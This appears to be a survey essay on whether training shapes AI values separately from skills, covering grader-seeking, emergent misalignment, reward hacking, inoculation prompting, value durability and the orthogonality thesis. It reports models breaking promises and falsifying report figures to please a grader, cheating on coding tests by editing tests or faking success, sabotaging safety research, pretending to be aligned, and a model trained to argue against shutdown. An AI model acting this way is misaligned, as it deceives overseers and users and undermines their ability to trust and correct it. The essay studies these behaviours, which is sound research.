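Believing that the grader rewards completion roughly doubled the odds that the early checkpoint would break its promise, and multiplied the odds for the late checkpoint by about 68. The late checkpoint's written reasoning often made the choice explicit. Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint already broke the promise about as often as the copy that believed the grader rewards completion. A second task, in which the model could falsify figures in a regulatory report, produced a similar pattern.

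The researchers also tested three points of coding style, pitting the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law against each other in every possible pair. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided more strongly with the grader at later checkpoints, whichever party opposed it. In the pairs without the grader, the model's leanings stayed the same or changed comparatively little.

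This comparison matters because later checkpoints are more capable. If they had just become better at absorbing the documents or recalling them during a task, they should also have become more sensitive to the preferences of users, the leadership and the law. The researchers considered several other explanations, including the later checkpoints' longer reasoning, and found that none adequately accounted for the trend.

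A change in beliefs about graders is harder to rule out. A later checkpoint might be quicker to recognise that a task is the kind that a grader scores, and so act on a wish for approval more often even if the wish was no stronger. The evidence also comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The rise was weaker and less certain in two of the four main sets of tasks.

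### Three possible causes

Training for a skill can change a model's values in at least three ways. Greater ability might itself change the model's goals. The reward might reinforce a *proxy*, something that correlates with the intended goal during training, such as the grader's approval. Or the model might infer from its training what kind of character it is supposed to be and behave like that character elsewhere.

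These explanations make different predictions. If ability is the cause, any training that adds the same amount of skill should have a similar effect. If a proxy is the cause, the effect should depend on what the reward reinforces and should appear mainly when the model predicts that its behavior will be scored. If an inferred character is the cause, the same actions and rewards should have different effects depending on the kind of character they imply.

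The o3 results are most consistent with the model having learned a proxy, because the change was specific to the grader. But o3 became more skilled and gained experience with graders at the same time, so the run can't rule out an effect of greater skill.

A model can learn to pursue a proxy such as approval even when the grader makes no mistakes, because pursuing approval then earns as much reward as pursuing users' wishes. If the grader has a flaw, pursuing approval earns more.

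Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks with this kind of flaw. Both models had learned to pass by editing the tests. The researchers measured how far each model's choice between comprehensions and loops shifted with the grader's supposed preference. The average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model. Each comparison was with the original model, so the results do not separate the effect of the flaw from the effect of further training.

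### Insecure code and unrelated questions

The best evidence for an inferred character is *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads it to behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws but didn't warn about them. The model then sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

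Betley and colleagues used two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class about security. Neither dataset led to broad misalignment in the original tests, so practice at writing code, even insecure code, was not enough to cause it. The researchers suggested that intent made the difference, since someone who hides flaws in code for an unsuspecting user probably means harm. Fine-tuning on examples involves no grader, so a reward proxy cannot explain the result.

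How often models misbehave varies widely. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a study of nine open models in which training on insecure code raised the rate of misaligned answers only from 0.07 to 0.68 per cent. Dubiński and colleagues found that the rate can depend on small cues in the prompt. They trained GPT-4o on 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent ordinary helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4 per cent of its answers to standard questions were misaligned, but the share rose to 22.3 per cent when the prompt told it to fill in a template that looked like code.

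The second control dataset, insecure code that users had requested for legitimate purposes, also turned out to cause some misalignment. After Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on it, the model behaved well on standard questions but gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time when the questions mentioned preparing materials for a class. Models trained on secure code behaved well on both kinds of question. GPT-4o showed almost none of this effect, with a rate of 0.3 per cent.

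In another experiment, a model was trained on recipes, a fifth of which were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients. The rest were safe and contained no fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer to a user who was bored on a road trip, but gave one 8.7 per cent of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip. Its accuracy on a standard test of truthfulness did not fall. Training can therefore give a model a character that appears only in certain contexts, and ordinary tests of its values or skills may not detect it.

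Studies of models' internals support the idea of an inferred character. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a "toxic persona" feature that responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters in the training data. Of the features tested, it was the most effective at steering the original model towards misalignment. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that a feature associated with a helpful assistant became much less active in misaligned models. Strengthening it brought one measure of misalignment below 1 per cent.

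The bad character seems to draw on something already present in the model before fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) were able to use a model's activations before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to different questions would be afterward.

Kaplan prefers another explanation, that narrow training erodes the model's earlier safety training rather than teaching it something new. Erosion may well contribute, but it does not easily explain a result from OpenAI. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers in a narrow domain made the reasoning model o3-mini misaligned, and the effect was strongest in a version that had less safety training to erode and had never learned to refuse harmful requests.

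Two findings suggest that measurements of emergent misalignment can mislead. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to remove it almost at once, but largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Kaplan found that reasoning can hide the misalignment. He fine-tuned a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, it behaved like a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90 per cent. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the share grew.

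### Learning to cheat on coding tests

Training on insecure code is artificial, but developers can accidentally teach a model to cheat. *Reward hacking* means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the grader, for example by making a program exit before the tests run. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), using coding environments from the company's real training. They told a model about possible hacks, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents, and then trained it with reinforcement learning.

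According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the model learned to hack and also began to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned. When MacDiarmid and colleagues then added a prompt during training that described hacking as acceptable, the model still learned to hack, but its misbehaviour no longer spread beyond hacking. This technique is called *inoculation prompting*.

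Jose and Stastny reproduced the main result in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which gave the model an incentive to cheat. Models that learned to hack became more misaligned in several simulated scenarios, such as one in which a trading assistant could frame a colleague to expand its own role. Misalignment did not increase in models trained in a patched environment where the hacks did not work. It also did not increase in models trained with a prompt stating that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", although these models hacked too.

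The inoculated models and the misaligned ones earned rewards for the same kind of cheating, so a flawed reward alone was not enough to spread misbehaviour. Whether it spread seems to have depended on what the cheating implied about the model.

A further experiment by Jose and Stastny supports this interpretation more directly. They first trained a model on documents that described reward hackers as preferring consequentialist answers to moral questions, meaning answers that judge an action by its results. When the model later learned to hack, it gave consequentialist reasons much more often. Neither the documents alone nor hacking alone had this effect. The model had apparently learned from the documents that hackers prefer consequentialist answers, and then adopted that preference when it learned to hack.

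Training on documents did not break the existing link between hacking and misalignment. A model trained on about 56,000 documents that presented hacking as a useful way to find flaws described hacking favourably, even in debates. Yet it became more misaligned than usual once it learned to hack. A model's statements about a behaviour may therefore be a poor guide to how practising that behaviour will affect the model.

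Inoculation does not always work so well. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a prompt that told it to be evil, which should have accounted for the bad code. The model then gave misaligned answers when another prompt merely told it to seek the truth. Jose and Stastny report that a team at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models it tested.

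In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated Anthropic's experiment with four open models and found less misalignment in general. The models often learned to reward-hack, but the effects on other behaviour were inconsistent. In a scenario about framing a colleague, one small model misbehaved 65 per cent of the time in one run and 39 per cent in another with the same set-up. Some larger models were barely affected.

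### Cheating without a bad character

Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found that reward hacking did not spread to broader misalignment. They trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on many kinds of exploitable coding tasks without telling them that hacks existed, and the models discovered hacks on their own. For example, gpt-oss-120b replaced a system program with one that always reported success, and it often wrote "let's cheat" before it began. But on the misalignment tests from Anthropic's study, both models scored about the same as before training, with rates close to zero.

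Both models developed emergent misalignment when Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned them on bad examples. The researchers suggest that the synthetic documents in Anthropic's study may have taught its model to treat reward hacking as a single trait of a malicious character, whereas a model that discovers hacks by trial and error may learn only a collection of tricks. Even when warned in a prompt that hacking was evil, their models kept hacking without becoming misaligned.

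The reward-hacking models that Højmark and colleagues tested came from the same two original models and had become more sensitive to the grader's preferences. Together, these results suggest that a flawed reward can make a model pursue approval more strongly without making it malicious in general.

It is less clear how general the pursuit of approval is. Højmark and colleagues argue that their hackers had learned a broad tendency to please the grader, because the documents never mentioned the particular hacks. Yudelson and Ivanov doubt that their own hackers had learned one, because the models often gave up after one attempt in unfamiliar environments, even when more reward was available. Both may be right, because Højmark's tests were all coding tasks, like the hackers' training, and following a stated style takes much less initiative than finding a new way to cheat.

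A model's starting character may also matter. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that a character developers have deliberately taught a model can partly survive training that rewards hacking.

### Skill training with little effect

If greater ability changed values by itself, ordinary training on maths or code should change them. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, tested whether such training makes models more willing to help with harmful requests. They compared several models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The rate of harmful replies fell by 3.2 percentage points on average, but it rose by 24.8 points in two models that other teams had fine-tuned on written examples of reasoning.

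The results vary somewhat around the average. The table shows the rate of harmful replies to 1,000 harmful prompts for models that all started from the same 32-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5.

| Training on maths | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| None | 9.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 15.7% |
| Fine-tuning on examples (OpenThinker) | 27.5% |
| Fine-tuning on examples (s1.1) | 50.3% |

Reinforcement learning did some harm here, but much less than fine-tuning. In a smaller model specialised in maths, however, it reduced harmful replies to the same prompts from 62.6 to 38.0 per cent. Cho and colleagues report that reinforcement learning improved reasoning modestly at most, so its small effect on safety may partly reflect a small gain in skill.

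They offer a mathematical explanation for the small effect. Suppose a model can respond to a prompt in several ways. Reinforcement learning multiplies the probability of each way *r* by a weight *w*(*r*) that grows with its chance of success *g*(*r*), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

*w*(*r*) = exp(*g*(*r*) / *β*)

The number *β* controls how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. If *s*(*r*) is the chance that a response of type *r* is safe, the overall rate of safe responses changes by at most

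|Cov(*s*, *w*)| / E(*w*)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together, and E is the average, both taken over the model's original behaviour. If success has nothing to do with safety, the covariance is zero and safety does not change.

Suppose a model uses two methods equally often, and training raises the share of the more successful one to 90 per cent. If both methods are safe 80 per cent of the time, the overall safety rate stays at 80 per cent. If the more successful method is safe only 60 per cent of the time and the other is always safe, the overall rate falls from 80 to 64 per cent.

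This formula explains how a reward for success can leave other traits unchanged, but it assumes that training finds the best possible policy and treats each prompt separately. It therefore does not cover emergent misalignment, which happens because training on one kind of prompt changes the answers to another.

Other studies also suggest that the data matter more than the gain in skill. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), fine-tuning on code left models' moral reasoning intact, while fine-tuning on general helpfulness damaged it. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that models' stances on questions of value shifted early in fine-tuning on ordinary conversations and instructions, and that different datasets produced different stances. These datasets were meant mainly to teach models to follow instructions.

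Some evidence suggests that skill matters too. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on maths made most of the tested models more misaligned, and that harder problems generally had a greater effect. When Golechha and colleagues disabled the hacks but left the rest of the training unchanged, one of their small models still became slightly more misaligned. Neither result shows that skill was the cause, because harder problems also come with different worked answers, and any further training may weaken earlier safety training.

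### An experiment to separate the causes

None of these studies compares models trained on a sound reward with models that gained equal skill from a flawed one. Jose and Stastny's patched environment comes closest, but their hackers were rewarded for cheating on incorrect tests, so there is no reason to expect both groups to have improved equally at coding.

A better experiment would start four groups from the same model.

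| Training | Gains skill | Earns reward by cheating | Cheating implies a bad character |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
| Sound tests | Yes | No | No |
| Some exploitable tests, and a prompt that permits cheating | Yes | Yes | No |
| Some exploitable tests, and a prompt that forbids cheating | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A model that can cheat on every task is unlikely to learn to code, so all three trained groups would need to share some tasks with sound tests. The researchers would measure skill on new problems that no model can cheat on, and compare checkpoints where the groups score the same. They could then apply Højmark's method to measure reward-seeking, and test for misbehaviour in unrelated situations. Each group would need several runs, because results can differ greatly between runs.

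Suppose beliefs about the grader change the rate of broken promises by 15 percentage points in the untrained model, 20 in the group with sound tests and 55 in the group that had permission to cheat. Most of the 40-point increase from the untrained model to the last group would then come from the flawed reward. If only the group that cheated against instructions misbehaved in unrelated situations, the likely cause would be what the model inferred about its own character.

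If the group with sound tests also reached 55 points, a flawed reward would not be necessary to produce that score. Greater skill would still not be the only explanation, because that group would also have been trained to satisfy a grader. A fifth group could gain the same skill without a grader by fine-tuning on correct solutions, although it might then pick up character traits from whoever wrote them.

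## Whether values can be trained separately from skills

Developers often want to change how a model treats people without making it worse at maths or coding. The mathematics of preference optimisation seems to allow this, because a trained model can be written as the product of an earlier model and a reward.

### A reward added to a reference

Preference optimisation starts from a *reference policy*, usually the model as it was after supervised fine-tuning. In the standard version, training rewards the replies people prefer and penalises the model for moving away from the reference. The best policy under these two pressures is

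*π*(*y*) = *π*ᵣₑբ(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*) / *β*) / *Z*

Here *π*ᵣₑբ(*y*) is the probability that the reference gives reply *y*, and *r*(*y*) is the reward for that reply. *β* sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point, as in Cho and colleagues' formula for maths training. *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak poem. The reference model produces flattery with probability 0.8 and honest criticism with probability 0.2. The developer gives honesty a reward of 1 and flattery a reward of 0, and sets *β* to 0.5.

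flattery: 0.8 × exp(0) = 0.8

honesty: 0.2 × exp(2) ≈ 1.48

Dividing by the total, 2.28, gives about 0.35 for flattery and 0.65 for honesty.

Values and skills seem cleanly separated here. The reference model supplies the grammar and the knowledge of poetry, and the reward supplies the preference for honesty. A developer who rewarded flattery instead would get a model that flatters 97 per cent of the time and draws on the same knowledge. If two honest replies earn the same reward, training also leaves their relative odds unchanged, so it doesn't disturb the model's choice of words.

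But the split depends on which reference we choose. The original model already preferred flattery by four to one, and the formula counts that preference as part of the reference. If another developer starts from a model that flatters half the time and gives honesty a reward of only 0.31, the result is again 0.35 for flattery and 0.65 for honesty. We could also take the finished model as the reference and set every reward to zero. The same behaviour is compatible with all three rewards, just as the umbrella choice was compatible with many pairs of probabilities and utilities.

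The formula applies to any reward, including one for correct sums. It separates what the model did before a stage of training from what that stage added, and either part can contain both values and skills.

Real training may not reach the best policy either. According to the formula, a smaller *β* should let the model move further from the reference. *Value Drifts* reports this pattern for PPO, which trains a separate network to predict the reward, but the opposite for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of replies without that network.

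### Stances that move while test scores hold

The same study provides evidence that a model's expressed values can change without a loss of general skill. The researchers asked four models 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, at intervals during training. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

One study compared fine-tuning on WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with chatbots, with fine-tuning on Alpaca, a dataset of synthetic instructions and answers. WildChat raised a small Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, and most of this change came in the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised it by only 1 point, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points. These shifts matched the data, since 72.3 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67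 per cent of the Alpaca ones were supportive. The models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning did not fall.

Preference optimisation with two popular datasets then changed the models' stances much less. The researchers call the effect minimal, although in one case the probability of a supportive answer on climate change rose by 27 points. They found that the preferred and rejected replies in these datasets usually differed in style but seldom in stance, so the models could learn little about stances from them.

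To test this explanation, the researchers built 9,453 pairs of replies, with one reply supporting a position and the other opposing it. Training a Llama model to prefer the supportive replies raised its support for immigration by 53 points with DPO, but not at all with PPO. DPO was less effective at teaching a stance that the reference model rarely took. We would expect this from the formula, because a rare reply needs a larger reward to become common.

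These results pass the dissociation test in one direction, because stances changed while test scores held steady. However, a model that learns to answer "there are many views on this" may have learned a way of talking rather than a value. Broad tests can also miss the loss of a narrow skill.

### Rewarding honesty and caution

At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of behaviour in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They wrote conversations in settings such as health, law and engineering, each calling for one of 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They trained one model with 5 per cent of its reinforcement learning on these conversations and the rest on ordinary tasks. They trained a second model with the same amount of computing on ordinary tasks alone.

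The first model did better than the second on 44 of 53 other tests of safety and benefit to users, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. The first model also matched or beat the second on every test of skill.

| Test | Ordinary training | With 5% on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
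| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 76.2% |
| HMMT (competition maths) | 66.2% | 71.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23.4% | 30.5% |
| Instruction following | 16.4% | 17.6% |

The differences in maths and instruction following could be due to chance. The other two differences are larger, and we would not expect them if values and skills were completely independent. One possible reason is that some of the traits are partly skills. A truthful answer requires knowledge, and a model that can detect its own uncertainty may catch more of its mistakes. Across OpenAI's models, trait scores correlated strongly with scores for factual accuracy.

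Another experiment isolated the effect of the reward by using the same conversations but rewarding general helpfulness instead of the traits. Rewarding the traits had significantly improved results on seven of ten representative tests, while rewarding general helpfulness significantly improved none. The text of the conversations was therefore not enough to produce the change.

The traits also carried over between subjects. When the extra conversations were all about health, the model still did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on coding tasks. Narrow training on good behaviour had broad effects, which resembles emergent misalignment in reverse.

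The training made the model more cautious. It refused 2.7 per cent of everyday requests, compared with 1.5 per cent for the model with ordinary training. Refusals do not explain most of the improvement, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that both models answered. But a user whose request is refused gets no benefit from the model's skill, even if the skill is intact.

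### When teaching a value costs skill

Other attempts to teach values have damaged skills. de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, traced some of this damage to who had written the training examples. (SFT is supervised fine-tuning.)

One study trained a small Qwen model either to show concern for animals or to argue against being shut down. GPT-4.1 drafted the training answers, and either GPT-4.1 or the small Qwen model then rewrote them to bring out the reasons for the behaviour. GPT-4.1's rewrites taught the trait more strongly than the small model's own, but lowered its GPQA scores more. Rewrites by a newer Claude model also lowered GPQA scores, while rewrites by a larger Qwen model preserved them about as well as the small model's own. The damage therefore seems to come from training a model on text unlike its own rather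 than from a weak teacher.

The researchers then examined a larger Qwen model that another team had trained on Claude's answers. The answers applied a philosophy of impermanence, which was meant to make the model less self-interested. The model behaved better in simulated scenarios but lost accuracy on GPQA. Mixing Qwen's own answers to general questions into the training data from the start recovered most of the accuracy and kept the good behaviour. Claude's answers to the same questions did not restore accuracy.

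This suggests that the developer could teach the same outlook with much less damage by changing the rest of the training data. However, GPQA covers only one kind of skill, and the researchers did not check whether the model still reasoned as well on questions close to the philosophy it had learned.

A behaviour that a model learns while training on one skill can also fail to carry over to other tasks. In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained a model on maths solutions that put the final answer in a box. It then boxed only 10.3 per cent of its answers to other questions. When each training example began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 94.5 per cent. An unrelated sentence raised it to 62.5 per cent, which the researchers could not explain. Boxing is only a formatting habit, but a developer who taught honesty only through maths problems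 could face the same difficulty.

### Whether later training can undo a preference

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, studied how a model's training history affects attempts to change its preferences. They used survey questions that the majorities of two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, answered differently. They fine-tuned models on 11 mixtures of the two groups' answers, ranging from only one group's to only the other's. They then trained some of the models further with DPO, with GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning), or with both in either order.

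The models generally exaggerated the imbalance in their data when they answered without reasoning first. For example, a model trained on 70 per cent Democratic answers would tend to side with Democrats more than 70 per cent of the time on questions covered in training. Running DPO before GRPO exaggerated the imbalance least, and the opposite order exaggerated it much more.

The researchers then tried to restore an even balance in 11 versions of a Llama model, which ranged from almost fully Republican to almost fully Democratic. A second round of fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture of answers from both sides worked for all of them. A balanced mixture did little with DPO, where correcting a strong preference took a clear majority of answers from the other side. With some training sequences that included GRPO, no mixture could restore balance to certain models.

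Even when two models ended up giving similar answers, the way they were trained could affect how easily those answers changed. The table covers Llama models trained in two stages. The third column shows how often an answer switched sides when the prompt told the model to ignore its earlier instructions and give the other group's answer. The fourth shows how often it switched when the researchers scaled down the weight changes from the second stage.

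| Preference after first stage | Final preference | Switched when instructed | Switched after weakening the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 58% | 7% |
| Republican | Neutral | 7% | 1% |
| Democratic | Neutral | 5% | 21% |
| Republican | Republican | 2% | 0% |
| Republican | Democratic | 2% | 59% |

The models in the first three rows would all look balanced in an opinion survey, but those that had once taken a side were much harder to sway with an instruction. In the last row, weakening the second stage often brought back Republican answers, which suggests the second stage hadn't erased the first preference. Measuring a model's current preferences therefore doesn't show everything training has left in its weights.

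Liu and colleagues found no systematic relationship between a model's scores on tests of general skills and the mixture of opinions in its training data, although post-training itself sometimes changed the scores. This is good evidence that values can be trained separately from skills, because models with opposite political preferences could be about equally capable.

Their last experiment shows one way that teaching a model skills can also change its values. They had the politically trained models answer questions in maths, general knowledge and common-sense reasoning, then fine-tuned smaller models on those answers. The smaller models moved towards their teachers' opinions in every combination tested, although none of the questions called for an opinion. A developer who uses one model's answers to teach another maths may therefore pass on some of the first model's preferences.

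### Whether taught values last

Training a model on a new skill may remove a value it learned earlier. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, researchers taught gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America and prefer six listed cheeses. The model had neither of the last two preferences beforehand, which made it easier to measure how well the training had worked.

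The researchers wrote three versions of these rules. One gave no reasons, one gave the model's constitution, which assigned the rules, as the reason to follow them, and one derived the other four rules from the rule about America. After training, all three models almost always chose American companies and the listed cheeses, and they scored close to the original model in science and instruction following.

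Two of the models were then trained to fix software bugs with ordinary reinforcement learning, with safeguards against tampering with the tests. The share of choices favouring the American option fell to 59.5 per cent in the model with assigned rules and to 77.0 per cent in the model whose rules were based on American interests. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the difference between them may be due to chance.

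The bug-fixing tasks did not reward a dislike of America, so this is a failure on the development test. It doesn't show that skill at fixing bugs conflicts with the preference for America, because any further training might have weakened that preference. After another kind of training that did not reward breaking the rules, the preference for the listed cheeses stayed at 90 per cent or higher, while the preference for America ended between 18.8 and 89.0 per cent. Values that a model learns together can therefore fade at different rates.

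When later training did reward breaking the rules, the models learned to break them. In one set-up they learned more slowly than the original model but nearly caught up by the end. Continuing to reward rule-following during this training slowed the learning in that set-up but made no difference in another.

Many of the models still referred to their rules when they broke them. In one experiment, 92 per cent of their harmful answers followed written reasoning that the rules did not apply, compared with 34 per cent for the original model after the same training. Perhaps they still wanted to follow the rules but had come to believe that the rules covered fewer cases, or perhaps the argument was only an excuse. As with the doorway agent, we cannot tell from behaviour alone whether the belief or the want has changed.

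The earlier teaching still had some effect on behaviour that the later training did not reward. After learning to cheat on coding tasks, the taught models gamed unfamiliar writing tasks about half as often as the original model did after the same training.

Earlier results are also mixed. As *It's Just a Small Weapon* reports, Schoen and colleagues found in 2025 that the effects of training against *scheming* (covertly pursuing unintended goals) weakened only slightly during later reinforcement learning for capabilities. Korbak and colleagues found in 2026 that capability training could erase some of the effects of *alignment midtraining*, in which a model reads documents about good behaviour before post-training. The difference may depend partly on whether later training rewards the opposite of the taught values, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the preference for America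 faded without any such reward.

How a model learned a behaviour may also affect how much of it later training removes. In their work on the philosophy of impermanence, de la Fuente and Conmy gave two finished models further training on Qwen's own answers to harmless general questions. At its worst point, a model that had learned the philosophy from example answers alone lost 88 per cent of its improvement in behaviour. A model that had first read documents about the philosophy lost 39 per cent. Both models recovered accuracy on GPQA during the same training, so their skill rose as their good behaviour declined. The comparison used one run per model.

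Jagadeesh and colleagues tested durability by fine-tuning models to give bad medical advice. A model that had not been through reinforcement learning then scored 36 points worse than before on a general test of misalignment, while the model trained on beneficial traits scored only 8 points worse. The researchers point out that the first model had missed all of the reinforcement learning, not just the part on beneficial traits. The extra durability might therefore come from heavy reinforcement learning of any kind.

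### Designs with a separate place for values

Some researchers have proposed systems that, unlike today's language models, give values a part of their own.

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun describes an agent with a world model that predicts the results of plans, a *cost module* that scores those results, and an actor that searches for the plan with the lowest cost. The designers build in one part of the cost module, which never changes. The other part, a critic, learns to predict the built-in part's later output. The built-in part would hold the agent's values, and the critic would provide its value estimates.

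LeCun's design can work only if the world model predicts well enough to plan with and the built-in part recognises what the designers care about. A sensor can report a low battery, but no sensor detects dishonesty. Byrnes's account of the brain has the same difficulty with social instincts. The designers could train a dishonesty detector, but part of the agent's values would then depend on what the detector had learned. LeCun presented the design as a direction for research, not a finished system.

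Yoshua Bengio goes further with "Scientist AI", an attempt to build a predictor with no goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that estimates how likely statements are to be true, given a fixed body of evidence. Any goals would be in separate code that people can inspect.

The design is meant to keep a language model from absorbing human attitudes along with facts. Before training, a separate process would label most text as something a person said. Given the sentence "red is the best colour", the predictor would learn that a certain person wrote it and look for facts that explain why, rather than learn to continue the sentence.

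Training must also never favour a predictor because of what its predictions cause. The researchers illustrate this with a number that moves up or down by one at each step, partly in response to published forecasts. A predictor steering the number to 5 would push it up from both −3 and 3. In the example, a predictor with no stake in the outcome has to treat the two directions symmetrically, so if it pushes up at 3, it must push down at −3, and it can't steer the number to 5 from both starting points. The researchers acknowledge that it could still steer the number towards zero.

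People would set the values in a *guardrail*, which checks each prediction before the system releases it. They specify a harmful event and a limit on how much a release may raise the log-odds of that event. For a probability *p*, the log-odds are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The predictor estimates the chance of the event with and without the release, and the guardrail compares the two. Suppose the limit is 1, and the chance of harm is 1 per cent if the system stays silent and 3 per cent if it answers. The log-odds rise from −4.60 to −3.48, an increase of 1.12, so the system withholds the answer. If answering raised the chance only to 2 per cent, the increase would be 0.70 and the system would answer. Changing the limit changes how cautious the system is without changing the predictor.

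The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm, so a predictor that consistently underestimated harm could get past it. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most

*C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The researchers argue that both numbers should be small, because causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors and nothing in training rewards that coordination. They have not measured either number for a real system.

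Much of the design also remains to be built. The researchers specify what the labelling process must achieve but do not give a complete method. They say it is hard to verify from a system's behaviour that its training ignored consequences. The proof does not cover misuse, mistakes caused by missing data, or the safety of agents built around the predictor. The design rules out training the predictor by rewarding it for results in the world, so it would have to become capable without a method that developers of current models increasingly use.

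Bengio founded a non-profit in Montreal, LawZero, to develop the system. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and testing the system's core components. In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million in funding from Canada and Germany. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that estimates whether another AI system's actions would cause harm and blocks those that are too risky.

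## What the evidence means for the orthogonality thesis

In 2012, Bostrom stated the orthogonality thesis as the claim that an agent with "more or less any level of intelligence" could have "more or less any final goal", meaning something it wants for its own sake. No experiment on brains or trained networks can refute this claim, because it is about which agents could exist. The experiments are relevant to several stronger claims that people also call the orthogonality thesis.

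The words "more or less" in the thesis allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have room for a complicated goal, and a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) points out that Bostrom called these constraints weak in his paper but not in his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*. It argues that they exclude so many combinations that the thesis fails as worded. But the goals they exclude are mostly too complex for the agent or self-defeating, unlike making paperclips, the stock example of a dangerous goal for an AI.

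Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, gives a weak and a strong form of the thesis in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. The weak form is that for any goal an agent could feasibly pursue, there could be an arbitrarily intelligent agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that such an agent needs no more complexity or computing power than the goal itself requires.

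In a thought experiment meant to make the strong form plausible, aliens offer people a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of paperclips. According to the strong form, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be at least as good at making them as people who wanted the money. Neither form covers goals that nobody could achieve, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

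### Four claims under one name

In debates about AI, "orthogonality" can mean any of four claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Such agents are possible | A design that works, or a proof that some combination cannot exist |
| They cost nothing extra to build | A comparison of the resources that agents with different goals need to be equally capable |
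| Someone can swap a running agent's goal | Edits that change what an agent wants, followed by tests of its knowledge and skill |
| Training produces goals that are independent of ability | Measurements of many trained agents, or of one agent as it gains skill |

A single design with a given combination of intelligence and goals is enough to show that the combination is possible. Arbital cites mathematical formulas for agents with unlimited computing power, in which the designer can fill in any goal. Evidence that values and capabilities share circuits in the brain or weights in a language model doesn't count against this possibility. Stuart Armstrong makes a stronger claim in *Arguing orthogonality, published form*. He argues that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same is true of any superintelligence they could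 build directly or indirectly.

The strong form of the orthogonality thesis compares the efficiency of agents with different goals. Beren Millidge argued that separating values from capabilities is inefficient, but he was comparing an agent that can switch goals with a specialist that can't. The agents in the strong form could all be specialists. A paperclip-maker and a cancer researcher may be equally efficient even if each has its goal mixed into every weight.

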